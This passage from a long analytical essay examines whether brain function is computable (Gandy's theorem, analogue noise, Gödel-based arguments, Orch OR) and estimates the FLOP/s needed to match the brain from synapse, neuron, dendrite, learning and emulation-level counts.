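Arrighi and Dowek show that the theorem fails if they drop any one of the assumptions. For example, if a cube could hold any whole number, a law of nature might replace each program's number with the answer to whether that program halts. If the laws could vary from place to place, that variation might contain the same answers.

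Relativity supports Gandy's assumption that influences travel at a limited speed. The assumption of finitely many states is harder to defend, because in quantum theory even the simplest system, a qubit, has a continuum of possible states. But a measurement on a qubit can give only one of two results. Arrighi and Dowek therefore assume only that any measurement of a finite region has a finite number of possible results, and they prove a quantum version of Gandy's theorem. They also have to exclude states whose mathematical description contains uncomputable numbers. They consider this exclusion fairly harmless if space and time are discrete, but admit that it matters more if space and time are continuous.

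*The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) defends this approach on the grounds that observations could refute each of the main assumptions once someone specifies a limit on the speed or density of information. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) goes further and says it is hard to imagine a buildable device that would violate Gandy's conditions.

However, some physicists and logicians have imagined one. In a design by István Németi and colleagues, a computer on Earth runs a program while an observer falls into a slowly rotating black hole. Gravity distorts time so much that the computer's endless future passes within, say, an hour on the observer's watch. The computer sends a signal if the program ever halts, so an observer who has received no signal after an hour knows that the program runs for ever. The design requires a computer that never breaks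 down and an observer who survives the fall, and its feasibility is highly controversial.

Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, replies to proposals of this sort that nobody has shown how a finite observer could use them to get the answers. More importantly for this question, a brain is nothing like the black-hole computer. Copeland and Shagrir know of "not a shred of evidence" that even the strongest version of the physical thesis is false in the actual universe, but they think it premature to call that version true. The narrower claim about brains is safer because it concerns chemistry and electricity at body temperature, which scientists already simulate successfully on a small scale, in single molecules, patches of membrane and individual neurons.

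Randomness is a smaller difficulty. Synapses release their transmitter partly at random, and no program can produce an endless sequence of truly random digits on its own. But a computer can use a sequence that passes every practical test for randomness, or take random digits from a physical source attached to it. No known cognitive task requires one particular random sequence.

The physical thesis leaves open how large the computer would have to be, and it does not guarantee that anyone could write the simulation. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's claim that nobody can obtain an adequate model of the brain is therefore a separate objection.

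### Continuous quantities and noise

The voltage across a neuron's membrane seems to vary continuously, while a digital computer stores each quantity to only a limited number of digits. The analogue objection is that the brain might depend on the digits the computer drops.

In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied idealised networks of artificial neurons that feed their outputs back to one another. They proved that these networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can if every weight is a fraction, such as 3/8, but can compute more if the weights can be any real numbers, including those with infinitely many digits that follow no rule.

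A simplified example shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose all possible programs are numbered, and the network has a weight whose first binary digit is 1 if program 1 halts and 0 if it does not, whose second digit does the same for program 2, and so on. If the weight begins 0.1101, the network doubles it to get 1.101, and the 1 before the point means that program 1 halts. The network then removes that digit and doubles again to get the answer for program 2. After a thousand doublings, it has the answer for program 1,000.

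The network only reads out answers that were in the weight from the start. Nobody could set such a weight without already having the answers, and there is no reason to think that evolution or learning would produce it. Each doubling also doubles any error in the weight, so an error of one part in a million would make the answer unreadable after about twenty doublings.

In 1998, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved a much more general result about networks of this kind with random noise added to their activity. For a broad class of noise, even very slight noise, such a network can reliably do no more than a machine with a finite number of internal states, which is weaker than a Turing machine with its unlimited memory.

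A neuron's voltage shows how severe the limit is. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) puts this voltage at about −70 millivolts at rest and typically +30 millivolts during a spike, a range of 100 millivolts. Suppose that noise usually shifts the voltage by about 1 millivolt in either direction (a figure invented for this example). Two voltages would then have to be about 4 millivolts apart for the rest of the cell to tell them apart reliably. That leaves 26 distinguishable levels, or 4.7 bits. Making the neuron ten times less noisy would add only 3.3 bits.

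The number of ions also limits how precise a neuron's voltage can be. Tegmark estimates that about a million sodium ions enter a typical axon during a spike, so each ion changes the voltage by roughly a ten-thousandth of a millivolt. Even if a cell could count every ion, the voltage would carry only about 20 bits, which is less precise than the standard 32-bit numbers in a computer.

Synaptic strength is also hard to read precisely. If a synapse releases transmitter in response to half the spikes that reach it, the receiving neuron would have to average over about 10,000 spikes to tell that release probability of 0.50 from one of 0.51 with reasonable confidence. At one spike a second, this would take nearly three hours, and the synapse might well have changed by then. This imprecision also helps determine how much memory a computer would need for each synapse.

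Even some researchers who believe that the brain does something uncomputable reject the analogue explanation. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński point out in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that synapses release transmitter in whole packets, and conclude that synaptic chemistry cannot supply the continuous quantities this explanation requires.

Noise in the brain also gives a reason to expect a digital simulation to work. The brain performs well even though its voltages constantly fluctuate, so a simulation with rounding errors smaller than those fluctuations should perform about as well. The simulation could not predict exactly what a particular person will say next week, because tiny differences can grow. But different noise in that person's brain might also change what they say, without making them any less intelligent.

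### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

Lucas, in 1961, and Penrose, in books from 1989 and 1994, claimed that mathematicians can outdo any computation. They based this claim on a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, precise enough for a computer to check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

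For any formal system that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical statement, usually called G, that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. The argument against machines uses this as follows:

1. Suppose that a program could produce exactly those arithmetical statements that a human mathematician can prove.
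2. These statements are then the theorems of some formal system, F.
3. Gödel's method gives a statement G that F cannot prove, provided that F is consistent.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The same reasoning applies to any program, so no program could match the mathematician.

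The argument does not establish that the mathematician can see that G is true. As Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional statement too. To prove G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and F is supposed to describe completely what the mathematician can prove. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If mathematicians were equivalent to such systems, we would therefore expect them to be unable to prove their own G, and nobody has shown that they can.

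Mathematicians accept the G for the usual axioms of arithmetic because they trust those axioms. But a program that uses the stronger axioms of set theory can also prove that G, so accepting it does not show that mathematicians can do more than computers. Lucas and Penrose need a case in which a mathematician can establish something that a program cannot, even though the program includes everything the mathematician knows, and trust in such a complicated program is much harder to justify.

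People may also be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, since an inconsistent one can prove every statement, including G. Lucas answered that people are fallible rather than truly inconsistent, because they give up a contradiction once they notice it. A program can also withdraw statements that lead to contradictions. Its statements so far then no longer form a fixed set of theorems, which the argument requires.

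In 1994 Penrose offered a version meant to avoid these replies. He imagined a mathematician who is certain that their reasoning is sound and supposes that it is equivalent to F, and he derived a contradiction from these two assumptions. Chalmers replied in 1995 that certainty about one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. The sensible response is therefore to give up the certainty.

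In 1951 Gödel concluded from his incompleteness theorems that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve. He was inclined to believe the first, but he did not claim to have proved it.

The argument also does not identify a task at which people beat computers. Given the axioms and rules of any suitable formal system, a program can write out the system's Gödel sentence, G, and show that G is true if the system is consistent. A mathematician can go further only with a good reason to believe that the system is consistent, and Gödel's theorems do not prevent a program from using the same reason.

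### Quantum proposals

Penrose concluded that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate. Standard quantum computing would not be enough, because Deutsch showed that a universal quantum computer can compute only the functions of whole numbers that a Turing machine can, although it can do some tasks faster.

An ordinary computer can therefore simulate a quantum computer, but it may need enormous computing resources to do so. A full description of 300 qubits requires up to 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the brain were a large quantum computer, every estimate of the ordinary computation needed to simulate it might be much too low, even though everything it did would still be computable.

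Penrose's proposal depends on physics that nobody has yet established. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of different states, such as being in two places. Penrose suggests that gravity makes a superposition collapse into one of its states when the states differ enough in how their mass is arranged, and that no computation can reproduce the result. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, suggested that this happens in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. In their joint theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), many of the protein units in these tubes enter a superposition together. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) summarises the theory's view that consciousness is a sequence of discrete events that no computable process could produce.

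The theory requires the superposition to last until gravity collapses it, but contact with the surroundings usually destroys superpositions much sooner, a process called decoherence. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside the cell. Tegmark calculated that a single collision between one of these ions and a water molecule would destroy the superposition, and that this would happen within about 10^-20 seconds. He calculated that a superposition of an electrical disturbance travelling along a microtubule would last about 10^-13 seconds. The quickest relevant events in neurons take about 10^-3 seconds, which is ten billion times longer.

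Hagan and colleagues accepted that neurons are unlikely to be in a superposition of firing and not firing, but objected to the microtubule calculation. Tegmark had considered a disturbance in two places at once, at least 24 nanometres apart. In Orch OR, each protein unit is in a superposition of two shapes, and Hagan and colleagues took the distance between the two versions to be about the width of an atomic nucleus, about ten million times smaller. They also replaced the electric charge in Tegmark's equation with the weaker effect of a molecule that is positive at one end and negative at the other. With these and other corrections, they calculated that the superposition would last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. They suggested that ordered water around the microtubules could extend this to between 10^-2 and 10^-1 seconds.

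Their reply shows that Tegmark's figure does not rule out Orch OR, but their own figures also count heavily against the theory. In their example, a superposition of a billion protein units takes half a second to collapse through gravity. That is at least 5,000 times longer than their corrected estimate of how long a superposition lasts, and five times longer than their most favourable estimate, which assumes ordered water. A larger superposition would collapse sooner, but more of the brain would have to stay undisturbed. Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025), in *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, use a different model and estimate that a superposition lasts about 10^-6 seconds. They propose experiments to test this. Such experiments are badly needed because all these times come from calculations that depend heavily on their assumptions.

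The most suggestive experiments involve anaesthetics. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules before exposing them to the anaesthetic isoflurane. The treated rats took longer to lose the reflex that turns them the right way up, as supporters of Orch OR had predicted. According to the review *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a later study broadly replicated the effect with other drugs that act on microtubules.

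Another experiment measured how far energy travels between light-absorbing parts of the microtubule protein. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that the distance was 6.6 nanometres without anaesthetic, 5.6 with etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, combines evidence from anaesthesia with reported signs of a large-scale quantum state in living human brains. Wiest, who also worked on the rat study, concludes that consciousness is plausibly a collective quantum state of microtubules.

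The rat experiments are decent evidence that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia. But microtubules also support the cell and carry materials along its axon, so a drug that stabilises them could change a rat's response to anaesthetic without any quantum effect. The energy measurements bear more directly on quantum physics, but the distance measured, 6.6 nanometres, is shorter than one 8-nanometre protein unit, and Orch OR needs a quantum state shared across an enormous number of units. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, which favours the theory, argues for measuring quantum coherence in microtubules directly. That would test the theory much better than more experiments on how quickly rats lose consciousness.

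Even a clear positive result from the anaesthetic experiments wouldn't be evidence that the brain does something uncomputable, because a long-lasting superposition is compatible with ordinary, computable quantum mechanics. Penrose added an uncomputable collapse because of the argument from Gödel's theorem, and that argument fails. Evidence for uncomputable physics is conceivable. Deutsch describes a physical theory which predicts that a certain device can identify every program that halts. Ordinary computers could test this prediction by running programs that the device says never halt and checking whether any of them do. The anaesthetic experiments don't test any prediction of this kind.

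### If the brain does use an uncomputable process

Even if Penrose is right, Chalmers's reply that engineers could build a device using the same process would still apply, because Penrose regards the brain as a physical system. Deutsch gives a general reason to take this reply seriously. If a physical system's behaviour depends on an uncomputable function, people could in principle use that system to compute the function. Engineers might grow microtubules in a laboratory and connect them to a machine, or find another material in which the same process occurs.

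If some process in the brain could not be computed, two of the five conclusions that people draw from the brain would still hold. Human-level intelligence would still be physically possible, and an artefact could still have it unless the process worked only in a naturally grown animal. Brain simulation would no longer support the claim that a digital computer of feasible size could have human-level intelligence. A compact program might still do the same tasks by a different method, but the evidence for that would have to come from somewhere other than the brain. The claims that engineers can find a working design, and will find it soon, would also be harder to defend if the design had to use a physical process that nobody yet understands.

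## Counting operations at synapses and neurons

If everything the brain does is computable, some finite amount of arithmetic would be enough to match it. The most direct way to estimate that amount is to decide which events in brain tissue matter to behaviour, count them, and multiply by the number of operations needed to imitate each one. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method and uses it to estimate 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A simulation that followed single molecules would need about 10^43 FLOP/s. Almost all of the difference comes from the choice of which events to count.

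### Enough bricks for a bridge

Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge across a river without knowing whether you have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists, so you examine it. If it is also brick, you can count the bricks and find, say, 100,000. This shows that 100,000 are enough, but not that 60,000 are too few, because a better design might use fewer.

If the old bridge is steel, you have to work out how many bricks it would take to replace each girder. The brain is closer to this case, since neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. You can still find a number of bricks that would be enough, but there is no clear answer to how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge. Carlsmith thinks the same is true of the popular question of how many FLOP/s are equivalent to a brain.

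Carlsmith's figures are therefore estimates of computing power that would be enough to match the brain's task performance, given the right software, but less might also suffice. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, expects that for some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. For those tasks, a sufficient amount of computing power would also be close to the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate this idea.

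Counting operations requires a rule about what to leave out. Under Carlsmith's rule, a process inside a cell matters to a task only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that got every cell's signals right could do the brain's tasks while leaving out nearly all the chemistry inside the cells. The rule seems sound, but most of the disagreement is about a question it doesn't settle, which is how complicated the relation between a cell's incoming and outgoing signals is.

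### Spikes arriving at synapses

The basic estimate multiplies the number of synapses in the brain by the spikes that reach each synapse per second and by the FLOPs needed to imitate the effect of one spike. The low end is 10^14 × 0.1 × 1, or 10^13 FLOP/s. The high end is 10^15 × 1 × 100, or 10^17 FLOP/s.

The number of synapses follows from the usual figure of 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. The firing rate rests mainly on Lennie's energy-based estimate of 0.16 spikes per second. Even with values that all tend to underestimate the energy a spike uses, Lennie got only 0.94, so Carlsmith caps the rate at 1. An average of 13 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole body uses. Low averages are easier to believe given one estimate that over 90% of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. The weak point is that Carlsmith applies Lennie's figures for the cortex to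 the whole brain.

The amount of computation per spike is the least certain of the three. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight, which takes one addition. Some authors also count a multiplication, although the weight is only ever multiplied by 1 or 0, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition doesn't have to be very precise. Published estimates are 6 or 7 bits for a neuron's voltage and at least 4.7 bits for a synapse's strength, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough.

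Real synapses are more complicated than this. The channels that a spike opens take time to close, so the spike's effect on the voltage rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the shape of that curve can influence when the next neuron fires. Rahul Sarpeshkar, who compares biological and electronic computation, allows 40 FLOPs for computing the curve. Christiano thinks a program could imitate the randomness of transmitter release with little computation by drawing from a simple probability distribution, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considers it an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complex ways. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOPs covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some margin for unknown processes. He admits that he has no principled basis for his high and low figures.

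Changing the assumptions moves the total a good deal:

| Assumption | Low (FLOP/s) | High (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 spike per second | 10^13 | 10^17 |
| 10 spikes per second | 10^15 | 10^18 |
| Every synapse updated each millisecond | 10^17 | 10^20 |

A rate of ten spikes per second would mean that Lennie's estimate is off by a factor of ten or more. The last row is harder to dismiss. Carlsmith counts no operations for a synapse while no spike is arriving, whereas many brain simulations update everything at fixed intervals. With 1,000 updates a second, the number of operations no longer depends on the firing rate and is at least a thousand times higher.

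Carlsmith's approach is right on the simple model, because a synapse that receives no spike has no effect on the next neuron and a well-written program can skip it. The approach would be wrong if something that matters to the task keeps changing at the synapse between spikes, as it might during learning. Some brain processes are also much faster than a millisecond. For example, neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. If the whole brain needed that precision, which seems unlikely, even the figure in the last row would be far too low.

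People have been doing this multiplication since at least 1989, and their totals range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. Agreement between totals is weak evidence that they are right, because very different inputs can give similar results. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 spikes a second and got 10^16. Ten years later the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations a second and got 2 × 10^16. Kurzweil's synapse count was a tenth of Merkle's and his rate was twenty times Merkle's, so the differences mostly cancel. All these estimates use the same method, so if the method is wrong, none of them is a good guide.

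### Deciding when to fire

The computation needed to work out when each neuron fires can matter, even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one. A simulation normally updates each neuron's voltage at least 1,000 times a second, while each synapse receives a spike at most about once a second, so the total number of neuron updates is roughly similar to the total number of spikes arriving at synapses.

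The number of operations needed to simulate a neuron depends on the model. An integrate-and-fire model treats the neuron as a single leaky container of charge. In each millisecond, the program might move the voltage a tenth of the way back to its resting level, add the input from the synapses, and check whether the voltage has reached a threshold. If it has, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. This takes between 5 and 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or about 10^4 FLOP/s.

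The Hodgkin-Huxley model uses differential equations to describe how channels in a neuron's membrane open and close as the voltage changes. These equations produce the spike, so the programmer doesn't have to write a rule for it. By Eugene Izhikevich's count, simulating one neuron for a tenth of a millisecond takes 120 FLOPs, or 1.2 million FLOP/s.

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
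|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network, updated every 10 ms | 10^2 | 10^13 |
| Integrate-and-fire | about 10^4 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | about 10^6 | about 10^17 |
| Deep network trained to imitate a neuron | 10^7 to 10^10 | 10^18 to 10^21 |
| Detailed model with branching dendrites | perhaps 10^13 | perhaps 10^24 |

The first three rows cover the same range as the synapse estimates, and Carlsmith adopts 10^13 to 10^17 here as well. He thinks the brain's tasks don't require a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron.

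Some of his evidence comes from attempts to predict spikes. An extended integrate-and-fire model predicted 96% of the spikes of a more detailed model to within 2 milliseconds. When experimenters inject a fluctuating current into real pyramidal cells (the main excitatory neurons of the cortex) in a dish, simple models of this family predict 60% to 82% of the cells' predictable spikes. Another kind of simple model predicted the output of part of a rat's hippocampus during a memory task with about 95% accuracy.

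These results are encouraging but limited. Injecting current into the cell body bypasses the dendrites, where any complicated processing would take place. Nobody can record all the inputs to a neuron in a living brain, so nobody knows how well the models would do on realistic inputs. It is also unclear how good a score of 80% or 95% is. As Carlsmith points out, someone could predict a lot about human conversation from statistics on common sounds and turn-taking without being able to produce one meaningful sentence.

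One circuit whose function is known is a group of about 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters, which produces the rhythms that drive the stomach's muscles. Researchers have reproduced these rhythms with Hodgkin-Huxley models that leave out dendrites. Many different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties give nearly the same rhythm, so a simulation doesn't have to get each value right. But Eve Marder, who has studied this circuit for much of her career, says that some of the biological detail is there to smooth the change from one rhythm to another, and most models can't reproduce that. This evidence is also subject to a selection effect, because scientists publish simple models of the circuits for which simple models work.

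The basic integrate-and-fire model cannot reproduce the way many neurons fire more slowly as a steady input continues. Izhikevich's own model can reproduce this and most other known firing patterns, and it uses 13 FLOPs per millisecond. This makes 10^15 FLOP/s a reasonable default for firing decisions, though dendrites are the main reason to doubt it.

### What dendrites add

In the simplest models, dendrites are passive cables that carry inputs to the cell body. Real dendrites can produce local spikes, and inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. Spikes use energy, which suggests that dendritic spikes do something useful.

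Dario Amodei, then another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, argued that the extra computation for dendrites must be modest. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, a model without dendrites uses 1,000 FLOPs to add up the inputs and another 10 to pass the total through a nonlinear step, such as a threshold. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each branch adds up its 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear step, which takes 1,100 FLOPs for all ten. The cell body then adds up the ten results and applies a final step, for 20 more. This raises the total from 1,010 FLOPs to 1,120. Since dendrites form a tree, a neuron can't have more branches than inputs, and even with a separate branch for every input, the total would rise only about twelvefold.

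The argument works if the program recalculates every input at every step, but Carlsmith's estimate counts synaptic operations only when spikes arrive. On that basis, dendrites can require far more computation than synapses. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second gets about one spike per millisecond, which requires one FLOP on the simple model. If the neuron has 100 branches and each needs a 10-FLOP calculation every millisecond, the dendrites require 1,000 FLOPs in the same time. For 10^11 neurons, that makes 10^17 FLOP/s, which is at the top of Carlsmith's range.

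The best-known evidence for a much higher operation count is *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, which David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London published in 2021. They started with a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell in layer 5 of a rat's cortex, including its full dendritic tree. They fed random spikes through its synapses and recorded its voltage and output spikes. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict the output from the input, one millisecond at a time, and found that the smallest network that could do so accurately needed five to eight layers.

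Carlsmith describes the seven-layer version from the 2020 preprint. That network explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. For spikes it had an AUC of 0.9911, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike above a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The score is very good, but it overstates how well the network predicts spikes, because spikes are rare. A neuron that fires once a second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so false alarms in just 1% of the silent ones would produce about ten false spikes for each true one.

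Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let current through only if transmitter has reached them and the voltage around them is already raised, so neighbouring inputs reinforce one another. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed these receptors' contribution from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

The first layer of the seven-layer network has 128 channels, each of which applies a weight to each of 1,278 inputs at 35 time steps. This takes about 5.7 million multiplications, and the other six layers bring the total to about 9 million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, and the network runs 1,000 times a second, so it needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to imitate one neuron. A brain of 10^11 neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

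That total is probably much too high. Most of the brain's neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, which have far fewer synapses than a large pyramidal cell. Applying the per-neuron figure only to the 16 billion neurons of the cortex would lower the total to about 3 × 10^20. More importantly, the size of the network is only an upper limit on the complexity of the cell's behaviour, because a smaller network might also work. Beniaguev and his colleagues expected that people might find one. They also required accuracy to the millisecond, which the brain's tasks may not need. Researchers with other goals have used much simpler models. In 2003, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variance in the response of a different detailed pyramidal cell model, and a single layer explained 82%.

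A neuron may take a lot of computation to imitate without being able to do anything remarkable itself. Meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, for example, but nobody could use a hurricane as a supercomputer. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed a good test of what a neuron can do, which is to try teaching a single living pyramidal cell a task that a deep network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence against the simple models of neurons, but Christiano is very sceptical that the cell could learn such a task.

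However, the rat cell was itself a computer model, and a real rat cell may be more complicated. Carlsmith treats dendrites as probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions take, which seems right.

### Human and rat neurons

The human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect of a primate brain its size, which raises the question of whether the neurons themselves are special. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, including Beniaguev, Segev and London, compared human and rat neurons in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and in 2026 they released the trained networks and scores behind the comparison as *FCI neuron TCNs*. They adapted a method that Beniaguev, Segev and London had used earlier to find a network big enough to imitate a given neuron. This time they kept the network the same for every neuron and measured how badly it imitated each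 one.

They used detailed computer models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells. For each one they trained a network with three layers of 128 channels to predict the cell's spikes, repeated the training three times and kept the best result. They then turned its AUC into a Functional Complexity Index:

index = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log10(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The formula's denominator is always 2, which sets the scale so that a network with an AUC of 0.9 scores 1 and a network with an AUC of 0.999 scores 0. A higher index means a worse prediction, and so a neuron that is harder to imitate. For one human cell the AUC was 0.99277, which leaves an error of 0.00723, or 7.23 after multiplying by 1,000. The logarithm of 7.23 is 0.859, and dividing by 2 gives an index of 0.43.

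The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22, and the lowest human score (0.31) was above the highest rat score (0.25). An earlier version of the paper, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, attributes the difference mainly to the area and branching of human dendrites and to the density and stronger nonlinearity of their NMDA receptors. A review, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, compares one cell from each species using networks of several depths. The human cell was harder to predict at every depth.

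The index measures how poorly a network imitates a neuron, so the averages of 0.38 for human cells and 0.22 for rat cells don't mean that a human neuron does 70% more computing. Every cell got a network of the same depth and width, so imitating a human cell took about as much computation as imitating a rat cell but was less accurate. Because the scale is logarithmic, the gap between the averages means that the typical error was about twice as large for the human cells. To get a figure in FLOP/s, someone would have to enlarge the network for each human cell until the error fell to the rat level. The network might have to be twice as large or a hundred times as large. The result would still be the computation needed by this type of network, and it would have all the problems of the 2021 figure.

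The full title of Hebrew University's press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), suggests that the secret may lie in the power of a single brain cell. The data are too limited to support that claim, because they cover two species whose brains differ in many other ways and include no chimpanzee neurons. If chimpanzee neurons also scored 0.38, the index would explain very little about what makes people special.

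### Learning, glial cells and chemical signals

The budget so far assumes that synapses never change. A brain like that could probably get someone through a minute or two of tying their shoes, but people also learn new tasks, so a budget for everything the brain does has to include learning.

Slow changes add little computation because they are rare. In adult mice, 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, disappear and regrow over two weeks. If human synapses turned over at a similar rate, a brain with 10^15 of them would replace about 30 million a second. A program could use a million FLOPs for each replacement and need only about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s for all of them.

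The computation needed to model changes in the strength of existing synapses is harder to estimate, since nobody knows what rule the brain uses. In the classic proposal, Hebbian learning, a synapse changes strength according to the activity of the two cells it joins, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the standard method in machine learning, works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it. This roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi have proposed that each synapse contains several interacting variables, some quick to change and some slow, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. Carlsmith estimates very loosely that their model takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one number per synapse. He concludes that 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike would cover learning, which leaves his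 overall range unchanged.

Energy use gives this some support. Lennie estimated that over half the energy used by the cortex goes on ordinary signalling between neurons, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. If computation were proportional to energy use, including learning would less than double the computation needed for signalling alone. But computation may not follow energy use very closely, because a chemical reaction that uses almost none of a cell's energy can take a computer a great deal of arithmetic to simulate.

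The figure could be much larger, because learning may depend on far more than synaptic weights. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggests that the brain also adjusts its ion channels, which are much more numerous than synapses. Some learning depends on the order of two spikes only a few milliseconds apart, so a simulation might have to update each synapse every millisecond, even when no spike arrives. At one FLOP per update, that would bring the total to 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith answers that we know too little to rule such figures out, but that this does not make them the best guess. I think that is fair, but it is equally true of the low figures.

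At least some glial cells do more than support neurons. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes gradually build up a signal when the animal's attempts to swim fail to move it, and then switch it to different behaviour. Glial cells may still add little to the computation needed to simulate a brain. They are about as numerous as neurons, so if each took as much computation to simulate as a neuron, the total would only double. One estimate puts the energy use of a non-neuronal cell at about 3% of a neuron's, which would be surprising if glial cells did most of the brain's computation. However, a single human astrocyte may influence some two million synapses, and astrocytes can respond to activity at an individual synapse, so simulating an astrocyte could take much more computation than simulating a neuron.

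The chemicals that diffuse widely through the brain affect behaviour, but they are slow and imprecise as signals. A nerve terminal may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a large signalling molecule that drifts to many cells. A program could therefore update one shared value for a whole group of neurons every second or so. This would take very little computation, even if the signal is essential to a task.

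The direct electrical junctions between some neurons are fast, and they pass current all the time, not only when a spike arrives. A program might have to update them every millisecond, a thousand times as often as an ordinary synapse that receives one spike a second. They would then account for most of the computation unless they were a thousand times rarer than synapses. Carlsmith assumes that they don't matter much, mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor. This assumption is one of the weaker steps in his estimate.

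### How the level of detail changes the total

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a study for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists eleven levels of detail at which one might simulate a brain and estimates the computation for most of them. Each estimate is the number of items to track, multiplied by the FLOPs per item at each step and the number of steps per second.

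| What the simulation tracks | Items × FLOPs × steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 × 1 × 10^2 | 10^15 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^15 × 10 × 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Voltages and currents in small compartments of each cell | 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of small molecules in each compartment | 10^18 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^25 |
| Positions and states of protein complexes | 10^21 × 10^3 × 10^6 | 10^30 |
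| Individual molecules | 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^15 | 10^43 |

The figures in the second row actually multiply to 10^19. Carlsmith also noticed this inconsistency, but it makes little difference in a table that spans 28 powers of ten. Thirteen of those come from taking shorter time steps, twelve from tracking more items, and three from doing more arithmetic on each item. Molecules move so quickly that simulating them takes 10^15 steps for every second of brain activity.

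Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate, in the second row, is at least ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, even though both count spikes and synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom count an update to every synapse each millisecond, while Carlsmith counts one only when a spike arrives. They also had a harder goal, which was to emulate a brain, in the most ambitious versions with the memories and habits of one particular person. A machine that only has to do the tasks people do can use any simpler method that works.

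The level of detail a brain simulation needs depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that large-scale behavior can be predicted without tracking the small-scale parts. Engineers can predict how a laser's light builds up without following each atom, because the small-scale motions average out. They can't do this with a turbulent fluid, because small eddies affect large ones. If the brain has scale separation at some level, a simulation can ignore everything below that level, but if there is no such level, emulation is hopeless. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a suitable level exists and think it has to be found by experiment.

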